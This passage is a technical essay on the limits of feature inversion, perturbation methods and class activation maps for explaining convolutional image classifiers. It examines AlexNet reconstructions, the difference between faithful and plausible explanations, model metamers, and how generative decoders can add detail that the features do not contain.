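# Limits of feature inversion, perturbation and activation maps as explanations of convolutional networks

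## Three ways to explain a convolutional network and what each assumes

A convolutional neural network is a program that turns an image into numbers by passing small grids of weights over it, layer after layer. It is most often used for classification, where it computes a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "boxer" or "balloon". A training procedure adjusts the weights until the scores agree with the labels on a large collection of example photographs, often ImageNet, which has over a million. The trained network may classify new photographs very well, but reading its millions of weights does not explain why a particular photograph got a high score for "boxer". Researchers have therefore built separate methods to explain such scores. Many reconstruct images from the network's internal features, alter the input to find out which pixels matter, or draw a heatmap from the last feature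 maps.

### From a photograph to class scores

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels enters the network as 150,528 numbers, a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel. The first layer holds a set of filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3 × 3, for each incoming channel. At every position the layer multiplies the weights by the numbers underneath them, adds up the products, and adds a constant (the bias). The resulting grid of sums is a feature map. For filter $i$ at position $(u,v)$, with $x_j$ the $j$-th incoming channel, the sum is

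$$c_i(u,v) = b_i + \sum_j \sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} w_{i,j}(p,q)\,x_j(u+p,\,v+q).$$

Suppose a filter on a grey image has weights that are all zero except in the middle row, which is −1, 0, 1. It subtracts the brightness on the left from the brightness on the right. The result is 160 at an edge from dark (40) to bright (200), 0 over an even patch of sky, and −160 at an edge from bright to dark. The network then applies a fixed rule to each number, usually the rectified linear unit or ReLU, $\max(c,0)$, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The sky and the bright-to-dark edge then both give 0, so this feature map alone no longer distinguishes them. A filter with the opposite signs may still record the difference, so the layer as a whole need not lose it.

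Later layers do the same with feature maps in place of colours. *AdjointBackMapV2* (Wan and Choe, 2021) describes a typical layer in a small network, which takes in 32 feature maps of 16 × 16 cells and produces 64 new ones. Each new map needs 32 grids of 3 × 3 weights, one for every incoming map. The grids move two cells at a time (a stride of 2), so the new maps are 8 × 8.

Many networks shrink their maps by pooling instead. Max pooling divides a map into blocks, commonly 2 × 2, and keeps only the largest number in each. After $P$ halvings, the side of the map is the side of the input divided by $2^P$ (Bhati, Nahata and colleagues, 2026, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging*). VGG-16, a 2014 network still used in explanation research, has five pooling steps, which reduce the photograph's 224 pixels a side to 112, 56, 28, 14 and finally 7. The result is 512 feature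 maps of 7 × 7 cells, or 25,088 numbers. Laid over the photograph, each of the 49 cells in a map would cover 32 × 32 pixels.

A cell can depend on far more of the image than its own tile. After two layers of 3 × 3 filters, a unit already depends on 5 × 5 pixels, and pooling speeds up the growth, so the receptive field of a cell in VGG-16's last grid covers most of the photograph. The receptive field is an upper limit on the pixels a cell uses, and Wan and Choe (2021) found in *AdjointBackMap* that few filters in small networks made full use of theirs.

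The last step turns the feature maps into class scores. In many networks, global average pooling replaces each feature map with its mean, and a final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of these means. VGG-16 instead has three fully connected layers, in which every unit takes input from every number in the previous layer. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

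### Inversion, perturbation and activation maps

Feature inversion reconstructs an image from the numbers in one layer of a network, to find out what information about the original photograph survives at that depth. In *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014) start with random noise and adjust it until its features are close to those of the photograph. An image prior, here a penalty on extreme pixel values and abrupt changes, favours natural-looking pictures. If a dog's collar comes back in the right colour, the layer probably still held that colour, unless the prior supplied it. *Med-CAM* (2026), a method for medical images, still uses the idea, searching for the smallest pre-image that preserves a classifier's internal activations and its decision.

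Perturbation methods test which parts of a photograph the network's score depends on by altering the input and recording how the output changes. They need no access to the network's weights. Ivanovs, Kadikis and Ozols (2021), in *Perturbation-based methods for explaining deep neural networks*, trace the approach to the plain grey masks that Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus applied to photographs. A region counts as important if removing it changes the output considerably. Even 49 tiles allow about 560 trillion combinations of removals, so every practical method tries only some of them. LIME hides various sets of regions and fits a simple linear model to the resulting scores, while RISE averages random masks, weighting each by the score it yields. The result also depends on what replaces the removed region, since a grey square and a blur change the image differently.

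Activation maps show where in the image the evidence for a class is supposed to lie. They exploit the fact that the last feature maps still have a spatial layout. Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues (2026), in *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, write the common form as

$$L^c = h\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big),$$

where $A^k$ is the $k$-th feature map, $\alpha_k^c$ its importance for class $c$, and $h$ usually ReLU. The original class activation map (CAM) of 2016 takes the importances straight from the weights of the final layer, which works only if global average pooling comes just before that layer. Grad-CAM derives them from gradients, the rates at which the class score changes with the feature maps, and so works on ordinary convolutional classifiers. Researchers usually apply it to the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16 that layer comes just before the fifth pooling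 step, so the heatmap has 14 × 14 cells; in ResNet-50, another widely used network, it has 7 × 7. Software then enlarges the heatmap and lays it over the photograph in colour.

### Wan and Choe's three objections

In October 2021, Qing Wan and Yoonsuck Choe of Texas A&M University named one limit for each of the three approaches. Inverting feature maps assumes a bijective property, perturbation confines the analysis to local features, and a heatmap does not have the dimensions of the input. They listed these limits in one sentence of their introduction, without argument or example, and did not say which limit belongs to which approach, so the pairing here follows the order of their two lists. The sentence introduces their own method, which reproduces a unit's value exactly as a weighted sum of the input pixels and the network's biases.

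The mapping from image to features is not bijective, as the sky and the bright-to-dark edge above illustrate, and Wan and Choe call inversion ill-posed for this reason in their earlier paper. But people who invert networks don't necessarily assume that the mapping is bijective. Mahendran and Vedaldi expected a representation to discard irrelevant differences between images, wrote that it "should not be uniquely invertible", and looked for several reconstructions of the same features. The variation among those reconstructions is their finding, because it shows which differences the layer ignores. Wan and Choe do not cite them. They cite Alexey Dosovitskiy and Thomas Brox, who trained a second network to produce an image from the features. The objection is stronger there, at least against a reader who takes the single output image for the only one that fits the features.

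The complaint about local features applies to covering one patch at a time with a grey square. It applies less well to LIME and RISE, which hide regions in different parts of the image at once. LIME is local in a different sense, because its linear model holds only for inputs close to the one under study. Wan and Choe's perturbation family also includes two methods that don't examine patches of the image: influence functions, which trace a prediction to training examples, and TCAV, which measures a network's sensitivity to a human concept such as stripes.

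The size mismatch is the easiest of the three to confirm. *A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling* (2023) makes the same point about activation-based heatmaps and attributes their poor resolution to the interpolation needed to enlarge them. The effect can be worse in medical scans. Bhati and colleagues calculate that a scan of 128 × 128 × 128 points shrinks to 8 × 8 × 8 after four pooling steps. If the points are a millimetre apart, each cell of the heatmap then covers about 4.1 cubic centimetres, which is enough to hide a small lesion. A coarse map can still identify the right region. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), the Grad-CAM maps have 14 × 14 cells, each covering 16 × 16 pixels, and they show the signing hand but not the boundaries of single fingers.

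Some of the poor fit comes from how Wan and Choe sort the methods. Four of these methods need a word of explanation:

- Deconvolution runs a network's steps backwards from a feature map to the pixels, using a record of where each pooling maximum was.
- Guided backpropagation is a similar backward pass that discards negative gradients.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides a class score among the units of each earlier layer in turn, until every pixel has a share.
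- Gradient saliency computes how fast the score would change if a pixel changed slightly.

Surveys usually group these methods by the signals they use. For example, *Attribution-based XAI Methods in Computer Vision* (Abhishek and Kamath, 2022) separates methods that need gradients from methods that only need to run the network on altered inputs.

| Method | Family in Wan and Choe's October 2021 paper | Family in surveys |
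|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | Inversion | Gradient-based (Abhishek and Kamath) |
| Guided backpropagation | Inversion | Gradient-based (Abhishek and Kamath) |
| LRP | Inversion | Activation-based (*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*) |
| Gradient saliency | Perturbation | Gradient-based (Abhishek and Kamath) |
| LIME | Perturbation | Perturbation-based (Abhishek and Kamath) |
| CAM, Grad-CAM | Activation maps | Gradient-based (Abhishek and Kamath); activation-based (*A Survey of Explainable AI in Deep Visual Modeling*) |

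Wan and Choe's arrangement has some logic. A gradient describes the effect of a very small change to the input, which makes gradient saliency a kind of perturbation, and deconvolution does carry features back to pixels. But Mahendran and Vedaldi had already said that deconvolution is not inversion in their sense, because it needs information from several intermediate layers and shows how an output came about, whereas inversion shows what information the output preserves. They also cite a result by Karen Simonyan and colleagues that deconvolution amounts to a sensitivity analysis, which would put it next to gradient saliency. Wan and Choe also changed their own arrangement, listing TCAV with CAM and Grad-CAM in the earlier paper but under perturbation by October. So deconvolution, guided backpropagation and LRP are accused of assuming a bijection largely because they are classed as inversion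 methods, although none of them requires that only one image could have produced the features.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A more serious worry for all three families is that people may prefer an explanation that looks right to one that shows what the network used. Ivanovs and colleagues describe a classifier that recognised horses in a standard photograph collection with unusually high precision because it had learned a copyright tag that appeared on some of the horse pictures. It would misclassify a horse if the tag was removed and classify a car as a horse if the tag was added. Given one heatmap of a tagged photograph that highlights the horse and another that highlights the tag, most people would prefer the first, even though the classifier relied on the tag.

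The map of the horse is plausible, meaning that it looks right to people, while the map of the tag is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the network used. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argued that researchers should define and test faithfulness separately from plausibility and treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. The paper was about language systems, but the distinction applies unchanged to images.

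Several common tests of heatmaps measure plausibility. In the pointing game, a heatmap passes if its highest point falls inside a box that marks the object. Other tests measure how much of the heatmap overlaps with a mask of the object. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that a heatmap can overlap perfectly with the human annotation and still be unfaithful, if the network relies on something outside that annotation.

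Deletion and insertion tests come closer to measuring faithfulness. A deletion test removes pixels in order of their supposed importance and measures how fast the class probability falls. An insertion test restores them in the same order and measures how the probability recovers. The sign-language study ran both tests on 200 images, using a blurred image as the fill. In the deletion test, where a smaller area under the probability curve means a faster fall, the area was 0.081 for Grad-CAM's order and 0.211 for random order. In the insertion test, where a larger area is better, it was 0.888 for Grad-CAM and 0.605 for random order. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* concludes that the network relies on the highlighted region as evidence. That seems too strong, because random order is a weak baseline for photographs of hands, and almost any map centred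 on the hand might beat it. Another check in the same paper is more informative. When the researchers replaced the learned weights of the last stages with random ones, the heatmaps faded to a nearly uniform field, so the maps do depend on what the network learned.

Deletion tests can also mislead because an image with many pixels blurred or missing may be out-of-distribution, and the probability may fall because the input is strange, whatever the missing pixels showed. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes this problem and reports a demonstration in which Samuele Poppi and colleagues built a deliberately absurd heatmap, Fake-CAM, that outscored leading methods on existing measures. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that two definitions of faithfulness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order.

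Ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of what the network used, would settle whether an explanation is correct. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025) argue in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* that without it, nobody can tell a wrong explanation from a correct one that exposes a shortcut. They had seen this problem in a network that estimates a person's age from a brain scan. For patients with multiple sclerosis, LRP marked the brain's fluid-filled ventricles as especially relevant, while SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the input, indicated that the network relied on them less than in healthy people. These accounts cannot both be true, and the maps do not show which one is false.

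Siegel and colleagues used about 45,000 brain scans to build tasks for which they knew which parts of a scan mattered. In the simplest tasks, a network had to predict a measurement of one brain region, such as the volume of the caudate nucleus, corrected so that only that region carried information about it. When they removed the region from the scans as a check, the predictions became nearly worthless. On these tasks, SmoothGrad was consistently accurate, while Grad-CAM often failed to find the right region and LRP highlighted large irrelevant areas. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM and LRP did better than SmoothGrad. They conclude that Grad-CAM and LRP suit natural images but transfer badly to brain scans. That may be right, but the evidence from photographs is weaker because nobody knows which pixels a network uses in an ordinary photograph, so a reference region there can only mark the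 object.

Artificial images are another way to get ground truth. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) describes a dataset of circles, squares and triangles, some very small, on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The background is unrelated to the class, so a heatmap that highlights it is wrong. But as *AttributionLab* (2023) notes, a researcher may know which features predict the label without knowing whether the network uses them. *XAI-Units* (2025) avoids this problem by pairing artificial data with handmade models whose workings are fully known, though such models may have little in common with a network trained on photographs. The brain-scan study falls between these approaches, since it uses trained networks and confirms what they depend on with a removal test.

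### How widely researchers use these methods now

Recent counts come mostly from medicine, where activation maps are the most common explanations. *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, a 2026 review, covers 305 studies that explained a model after training. Of these, 163 used visual maps such as Grad-CAM, and 111 used methods such as LIME and SHAP, which divides a prediction among the input features. Among 32 studies of three-dimensional scans, Bhati and colleagues found CAM methods in 21. Many medical papers offer no explanation. In *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer*, only 47 of 127 studies used any explanation method, and 31 of those used Grad-CAM. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method.

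Few of these studies test whether the explanations are faithful. Only four of the 32 studies of three-dimensional scans measured the quality of their explanations in numbers. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* (Al-Hammad, Khatatbeh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 61 studies, which used explanation methods 76 times in total. Grad-CAM accounted for 36 of those uses, and LIME and occlusion for two each; feature inversion is not listed. In 56 of the 61 studies, the researchers checked whether the highlighted areas were anatomically plausible, mostly by eye, but none of the 61 tested faithfulness.

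## Reconstructing photographs from the layers of AlexNet

AlexNet, which Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues trained on ImageNet in 2012, has five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones, the last of which produces 1,000 class scores. It became the usual test case for feature inversion. In 2014 and 2015, two groups reconstructed photographs from the same layers of AlexNet. One group's images from the deeper layers were fairly sharp but had lost the colours and positions of objects, while the other's were blurred but got both about right. Since the features were practically the same, the difference must come from how each group chose among the images that fit them.

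### Why the features do not fix one image

AlexNet takes a photograph as 227 × 227 × 3 = 154,587 numbers and outputs 1,000 class scores. If each colour value takes 8 bits, there are $2^{1{,}236{,}696}$ possible images of this size, whereas 1,000 scores of 32 bits each can form at most $2^{32{,}000}$ combinations. On average, at least $2^{1{,}204{,}696}$ images therefore share each combination. Nearly all possible images look like television static, however, so the count alone does not show that any two photographs get the same scores.

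The loss happens gradually. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, name ReLU and subsampling, of which pooling is one form, as typical causes of the ambiguity. They define the pre-image of a photograph $x$ at layer $i$ as

$$\{x^* : F_i(x^*) = F_i(x)\},$$

where $F_i$ is the network up to that layer. Each layer of AlexNet works only on the output of the layer before it, so two images with equal features at one layer have equal features at every later layer. The pre-image can grow with depth but cannot shrink.

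Early layers lose much less information. AlexNet's first convolutional layer produces 96 feature maps of 55 × 55 cells, or 290,400 numbers, nearly twice as many as the input. Its filters move four pixels at a time, so each step covers 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 new colour values and produces 96 results. Before ReLU, each result is a weighted sum of pixel values plus a constant, so recovering the pixels means solving linear equations, with about two equations for each unknown.

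Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution, because 96 copies of one filter would give the same equation 96 times. ReLU also weakens some of the equations, since a zero shows only that the sum was not positive. But if the filters differ enough, the photograph can be recovered almost intact. Pooling then shrinks the maps to 27 × 27 cells, which leaves 69,984 numbers, less than half as many as in the input.

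### Searching for an image with matching features

Mahendran and Vedaldi look for one member of the pre-image by minimising a sum of three terms:

$$\frac{\lVert \Phi(\sigma x)-\Phi_0\rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0\rVert^2} \;+\; \lambda_\alpha \lVert x\rVert_6^6 \;+\; \lambda_V \sum_{i,j}\Big[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2+(x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\Big].$$

Here $\Phi_0$ denotes the features of the original photograph, $x$ is the image under construction, and $\sigma$ is a constant that brings $x$ to the usual scale of photographs. The first term is the feature distance. The other two form the image prior. The sixth power penalises extreme pixel values, and the squared differences penalise abrupt changes. The weights $\lambda_\alpha$ and $\lambda_V$ set the strength of the prior relative to the feature distance.

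Starting from noise, the search repeatedly computes how the sum would change with each pixel and moves all the pixels a small step in the direction that lowers the sum. Each step also includes 90% of the previous one, which keeps the search from zigzagging. After a few hundred steps, the step size drops to a tenth, and the search continues until the image settles.

Mahendran and Vedaldi ran this search at each of AlexNet's 20 processing steps for 100 photographs that the network had not seen in training. They measured the error as the distance between the features of the reconstruction and those of the original, divided by the average distance between the features of two different test photographs. The error was 10.0% at the first convolutional layer, 8.5% at the class scores, and from 11% to 26% at the layers between them.

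The error measures how closely the search matched its target. It does not imply that the 1,000 class scores hold more of the photograph than the 290,400 numbers of the first layer, which would be strange. At the last layer, the search can adjust 154,587 pixel values to match only 1,000 numbers, so a close match is easy to find and gives little information about the picture.

The natural look of the deep reconstructions comes partly from the smoothness prior that Mahendran and Vedaldi chose, so it cannot count as a finding about AlexNet. They chose its strength partly by eye because they wanted visually meaningful images, which is reasonable for a visualisation. For the class scores, they used the strongest of three settings, although one a hundred times weaker cut the error from 8.5% to 5.3%. They report that when they lowered the prior considerably, the inversions stayed very accurate but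 had "barely any resemblance to a natural image". At the first layer they used the weakest setting, because the strongest would have raised the error from 10.0% to 40.8%.

Other results depend less on the prior. Reconstructions from the convolutional layers were recognisable photographs that became fuzzier with depth. Those from the fully connected layers showed arrangements of parts similar to those in the original, and one flamingo became several flamingos of different sizes in different places. Mahendran and Vedaldi also reconstructed images from each of two groups of channels that AlexNet keeps separate in its first layers. One group produced mainly broad areas of colour and the other mainly fine contrasts of brightness. Both reconstructions used the same prior, so it can hardly explain the difference between them.

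### A decoder that returns the average pre-image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a second network, called a decoder. They trained a separate decoder for each layer of AlexNet, using ImageNet photographs and their features, to minimise the squared difference between its output and the original pixels. A trained decoder takes about 5 milliseconds per image, compared with the 6 seconds Mahendran and Vedaldi reported for their search.

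Training on squared error has a consequence that is easy to miss. If several images could have produced the same features, the single answer with the lowest expected squared error is their average, so the ideal decoder computes

$$\hat f(\phi_0) = \mathbb{E}\,[\,x \mid \phi = \phi_0\,],$$

the mean of all natural images with features $\phi_0$, each weighted by how common it is. Where these images agree, the average is sharp, and where they differ it is blurred. The blur is therefore useful information about what the features leave open.

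Inversion methods can reconstruct different images from the same layer output, even when the image has only two pixels. Suppose a layer keeps only the larger of the two pixel values, and that value is 3. The output is the same for any image with a 3 in one pixel and a smaller or equal value in the other. A search with a prior for small pixel values, measured by the sum of their squares, returns (3, 0) or (0, 3), depending on where it starts. A search with a prior for smoothness returns (3, 3).

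The average of the pre-images need not be a pre-image itself. Suppose that pixel values are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 10. In half of the images that fit the output, the 3 is on the left and the right pixel averages 1.5. In the other half, the positions are reversed. Each pixel therefore averages (3 + 1.5) / 2 = 2.25 over all the fitting images. The ideal decoder returns this average, (2.25, 2.25), for which the layer's output is 2.25, not 3.

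The decoders recovered the colours and rough layout of real photographs from every layer, including the class scores, so AlexNet does not discard this information. Mahendran and Vedaldi's search had lost both in the deeper layers. It returned one of many images with similar features, and nothing in its objective favoured the one with the right colours. A property missing from a reconstruction of this kind may therefore still be present in the features.

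The opposite mistake is also possible, because a decoder can add what the features lack. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained other decoders on older, hand-designed image features such as HOG, which describes the directions of edges. They computed these features from greyscale photographs, so the features held no colour information. The decoders still coloured grass, trees, sky and sea, usually correctly, though they left some people grey and occasionally produced a wrong colour. The decoders had picked up these colours from regularities in the training photographs, where grass, for example, is usually green.

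A green lawn in a reconstruction is weak evidence that AlexNet's features encode colour, because the decoder could have learned that lawns are usually green. Dosovitskiy and Brox ran a better test by recolouring a photograph of a red apple green and blue. They passed each version through AlexNet and reconstructed it from the class scores alone, and the reconstructed colour followed the change. Blue apples are too rare for the decoder to have learned that colour as a default. They then removed either the five largest scores or all the others. The reconstruction depended little on the five largest, so the decoder relied mostly on small differences among the remaining scores.

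Two further experiments help to separate the features' contribution from the decoder's. Dosovitskiy and Brox fed the decoders random numbers with roughly the same statistics as real features. The decoders for the fully connected layers still produced somewhat realistic pictures, which shows how much the decoders contribute. Dosovitskiy and Brox also trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's to reconstruct photographs. This system could recover a photograph almost perfectly from the pooled output of the fifth convolutional layer, which has only 9,216 numbers. Reconstructions from the same layer of the original AlexNet were less accurate, so the layer's small size cannot be the only reason for the loss, and training for classification had removed information that the layer had room to keep.

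Dosovitskiy and Brox measured both kinds of error in a later paper, *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016). They compared their 2015 decoder and Mahendran and Vedaldi's search with a new decoder, which they trained simultaneously to match pixels, match features and produce images that another network could not tell from photographs. In the table, an error of 100% would mean that the reconstruction was as far off as a different image drawn at random.

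| Layer of AlexNet | Numbers in the layer | Search by Mahendran and Vedaldi: feature error / pixel error | 2015 decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox: pixel error | 2016 decoder by Dosovitskiy and Brox: feature error / pixel error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth convolutional, pooled | 9,216 | 19% / 71% | 35% | 37% / 43% |
| First fully connected | 4,096 | 19% / 80% | 51% | 48% / 55% |
| Second fully connected | 4,096 | 16% / 82% | 56% | 45% / 61% |
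| Class scores | 1,000 | 9% / 84% | 58% | 29% / 63% |

In images found by the search, the feature error falls with depth while the pixel error rises. At the class scores, the feature error is only 9% and the pixel error is 84%. Averaging decoders produce images with a larger error in features than in pixels. One that Dosovitskiy and Brox trained on pixels alone, for the first fully connected layer, had a pixel error of 46% and a feature error of 79%. AlexNet therefore responds to the blurred average quite differently from the original, as in the two-pixel example.

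Pixel error is a rough guide because it favours blur. Dosovitskiy and Brox point out that a pattern of zebra stripes differs less, pixel by pixel, from a plain grey image than from the same pattern shifted by one stripe's width.

### Images that a network treats as the same and people do not

If a network discarded only irrelevant differences, such as dimmer light or a small shift, a person would at least see the same thing in every image in a photograph's pre-image. A reader could then treat a reconstruction as a fair example of what the features mean.

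Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, tested this on people. They selected 400 ImageNet photographs from 16 everyday categories, such as bear, clock and truck. For each photograph they made a "model metamer", an image whose activations at a chosen stage of a network nearly equal those of the photograph. Like Mahendran and Vedaldi, they started from noise and used gradient descent (24,000 steps), but without an image prior.

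An image entered the experiment only if the match was closer than chance, judged against a million random pairs of training images, and the network put the image in the same category as the original photograph. Participants saw each image for 0.3 seconds, then a burst of visual noise, and then chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. Twelve such experiments were run with images, and the analysis included 270 people.

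In all ten standard networks tested, people recognised fewer metamers from later stages, and did barely better than chance on those from the latest stages. Many of these images looked like noise, but the networks still classified them like the original photographs, as intended. Networks trained without category labels gave similar results, so the labels do not explain the effect.

Feather and colleagues also added Mahendran and Vedaldi's image prior to the search on AlexNet. People then recognised more of the metamers, but still far fewer than natural photographs. The prior also made matching harder. At AlexNet's first ReLU step, only 2 of 400 images passed the checks under the strongest smoothness setting. Feather and colleagues conclude that such priors hide how unrecognisable a network's pre-images can be to people. This is a fair warning against treating a reconstruction as a picture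 of what the network "sees", though Mahendran and Vedaldi had themselves reported the effect of a weak prior.

The metamers do not show that a network confuses one photograph with another. A search that starts from noise changes only what affects the features, so noise that does not affect them stays in the image. Other networks also mostly failed to recognise the late-stage metamers of a standard ResNet50, so much of a network's insensitivity to changes in an image is specific to that network. One could object that these results concern images that no camera would take.

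Jacobsen and colleagues have a stronger case because their images look much more like photographs. They built a classifier in which every step can be undone. It misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet test images, compared with 28.7% for VGG19 and 30.4% for ResNet18, two ordinary networks. Its final output has as many numbers as the input, but the classification uses only 1,000 of them, as class scores.

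Jacobsen and colleagues combined the class scores of one photograph with the numbers the classifier did not use from another, then ran the network backwards. The result looked like the second photograph but had exactly the class scores of the first. They say they could combine almost any image content with any set of scores this way. The method needs a network that can run backwards, but they got approximately the same result on ResNet152, an ordinary classifier, using a gradient search.

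In the apple experiment, the decoder could probably recover the apple's colour from the class scores because scores and colours are correlated in ordinary photographs, even though the same scores are compatible with almost any picture. Jacobsen and colleagues made images that break such correlations. A decoder's picture is therefore a good guess for photographs like those in its training set, but it may be badly wrong for an unusual image, which is often the kind that most needs an explanation.

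Training can change which differences a network disregards. Feather and colleagues found that people recognised more metamers from networks with adversarial training, which teaches a network to keep the right answer when an image is changed in small, deliberately misleading ways. But in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, Jacobsen (2019) found that such networks can be easier to trick with changes that alter what an image shows but not the prediction. The two results are compatible because Feather and colleagues looked at whatever a search from noise found, whereas Jacobsen looked for the worst case within a small distance of the original. Adversarial training may make the typical pre-image more recognisable without removing the most misleading ones.

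### Generative decoders

Newer decoders produce much more convincing pictures, which makes it harder to tell what came from the features. This problem had already appeared in 2016, when Dosovitskiy and Brox trained a decoder to match pixels and look realistic, but not to match features. It drew sharp objects that were not in the original photograph, because any realistic image that roughly fitted the blurred average met both goals.

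Their full decoder also returns only one image for each set of features. They considered adding random noise to get several, but training paired each set of features with only one photograph, so it would not have rewarded variety. In *Sampling the "Inverse Set" of a Neuron*, Hada and Carreira-Perpiñán (2020) studied single units of CaffeNet, a close copy of AlexNet. They searched for images that keep a unit's value within a chosen range and differ from one another as much as possible. For the "volcano" class unit, they generated 500 images per range, including lava flowing into water and ash clouds after an eruption. Images for low values still showed volcanoes, but with less lava and smoke. Comparing the ranges gives some information about the unit, but the images look realistic because an image generator produced every candidate.

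Diffusion models, which turn noise into a picture through many small corrections, provide an even stronger prior. In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) used a pretrained diffusion model, left its weights unchanged, and added a trainable network that feeds it a classifier's last feature maps. The model also receives a fixed text prompt for a high-quality, professional image. They aimed to produce a natural image with similar features rather than recover the original exactly.

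In a test on 10,000 photographs, the median cosine similarity between original and reconstructed features, where 1 would mean the same pattern, was 0.40 for ResNet50 and 0.61 for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network. ResNet50 gave the reconstruction the same top class as the original in 63% of cases, and ConvNeXt did so in 76%. These pictures cannot be pre-images in the strict sense, however natural they look, because their features differ from those of the originals.

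When Neukirch and colleagues averaged each feature map over all positions before passing it to the decoder, the similarity for ResNet50 fell to 0.09 and the agreement on the top class to 22%. They conclude that averaged features are too coarse for many purposes, but ResNet50 computes its class scores from exactly these averages, so a true pre-image would always have the same top class. The low agreement must come from the decoder, which failed to use information that the averages contain.

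Neukirch and colleagues also tested two other classifiers on the images reconstructed from ResNet50's features. Agreement on the top class was 60% for ConvNeXt and 65% for SwinV2, a transformer, against 63% for ResNet50 itself. They take this as a sign of robustness, but one would expect the same result if the diffusion model had filtered out the peculiarities of ResNet50. Other networks could not recognise most of the late-stage metamers of Feather and colleagues, which were generated without a prior. Images made this way, though less natural, may therefore reveal more about what is odd in a particular network.

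In *Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates*, Jin, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe how invented detail enters images reconstructed from limited measurements. The methods they study alternate between a step in which a diffusion model makes the image more natural and a step that corrects it towards the measurements. Unsupported content can enter in the first step, before any correction. They did not test classifier features, but a decoder that alternates in this way between a prior and a set of features should be open to the same error.

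One safeguard is to generate several reconstructions and compare them. *Feature Space Analysis by Guided Diffusion Model* (2025) shows three generated images for each photograph, with the distance between their features and the photograph's. Details that all three share are more likely to come from the features, though a strong prior can also add the same invented detail to each image. A better test is to change the original and check whether the reconstruction changes accordingly, as in the apple experiment.

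### Information that is present and information that is used

Even if a reconstruction passes every such test, and a dog's red collar in the picture does come from the features, the collar may not have affected the score for "boxer", because a layer can hold information that no later layer uses.

Reconstruction quality is a sensible measure for comparing how much of an image different networks retain, although a poor reconstruction may also mean that the decoder was too weak. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare SigLIP and SigLIP2, two related transformers that differ mainly in the tasks they were trained on. Both turn a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels into 14 × 14 × 768 numbers, exactly as many as the photograph has. With decoders trained in the same way on 115,000 photographs, SigLIP2 gave clearly better reconstructions.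 Because the number of features is equal, the difference probably comes from training, which for SigLIP2 included tasks such as writing captions and filling in hidden parts of images.

Explaining a class score requires knowing which information the network uses, as well as which information it holds. Jacobsen and colleagues trained a second classifier on the numbers that their invertible network left out of its class scores, and it did better than the network's own classification. The unused numbers therefore contained plenty of information about the class. A reconstruction that used them would show that information in full, and would mislead anyone who took the picture as an explanation of the network's classification.

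Their experiments with handwritten digits show what this can lead to. They added one pixel to each training image, and its position gave away the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on these images, but it misclassified 74% of test images that lacked the pixel, although the digits were just as legible. In another version, the background texture gave away the digit during training. When they shuffled the textures, the error rate rose to 88%, close to the 90% expected from random guessing. In both cases, inverting an early layer would probably have produced a clean digit, and a reader would naturally have supposed that the network recognised digits by their shape.

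Du, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion*, tried to turn inversion into an explanation of a particular prediction. They don't build a new image from noise. They mix the original photograph $x$ with a background $p$, which may be grey, noise or a blurred copy:

$$\Phi(x,m) = x \odot m + p \odot (1-m).$$

The mask $m$ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The aim is to find the smallest mask that preserves the features of a late layer. For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the mask kept both animals, because the layer held information about both. To explain "zebra" alone, Du and colleagues had to add a second stage that adjusts the mask according to the class score. This stage makes the method largely a perturbation method, so it raises the usual question of what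 should replace the hidden pixels.

Shu (2026) states in *From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* that "decodability does not establish model use". Shu also objects to searching for a matching image, because the starting point and the prior determine which of many candidates the search returns. Shu instead proposes tracing selected features back through the network in the exact state that the original photograph produced, correcting the signal at each step so that it estimates the activations of the preceding layer. This avoids choosing among pre-images, but the result depends on the original photograph as well as the features, so it no longer shows what someone could recover from the features alone.

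Shu does not treat the resulting picture as evidence that the network used the features in its prediction. To test whether a group of features mattered, Shu changed them inside the network and measured how much the leading class's margin fell. In all 48 combinations of network, layer and group size, changing the groups that the method ranked highest reduced the margin more than changing random groups of the same size.

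## Mapping a unit's activation back to the image exactly

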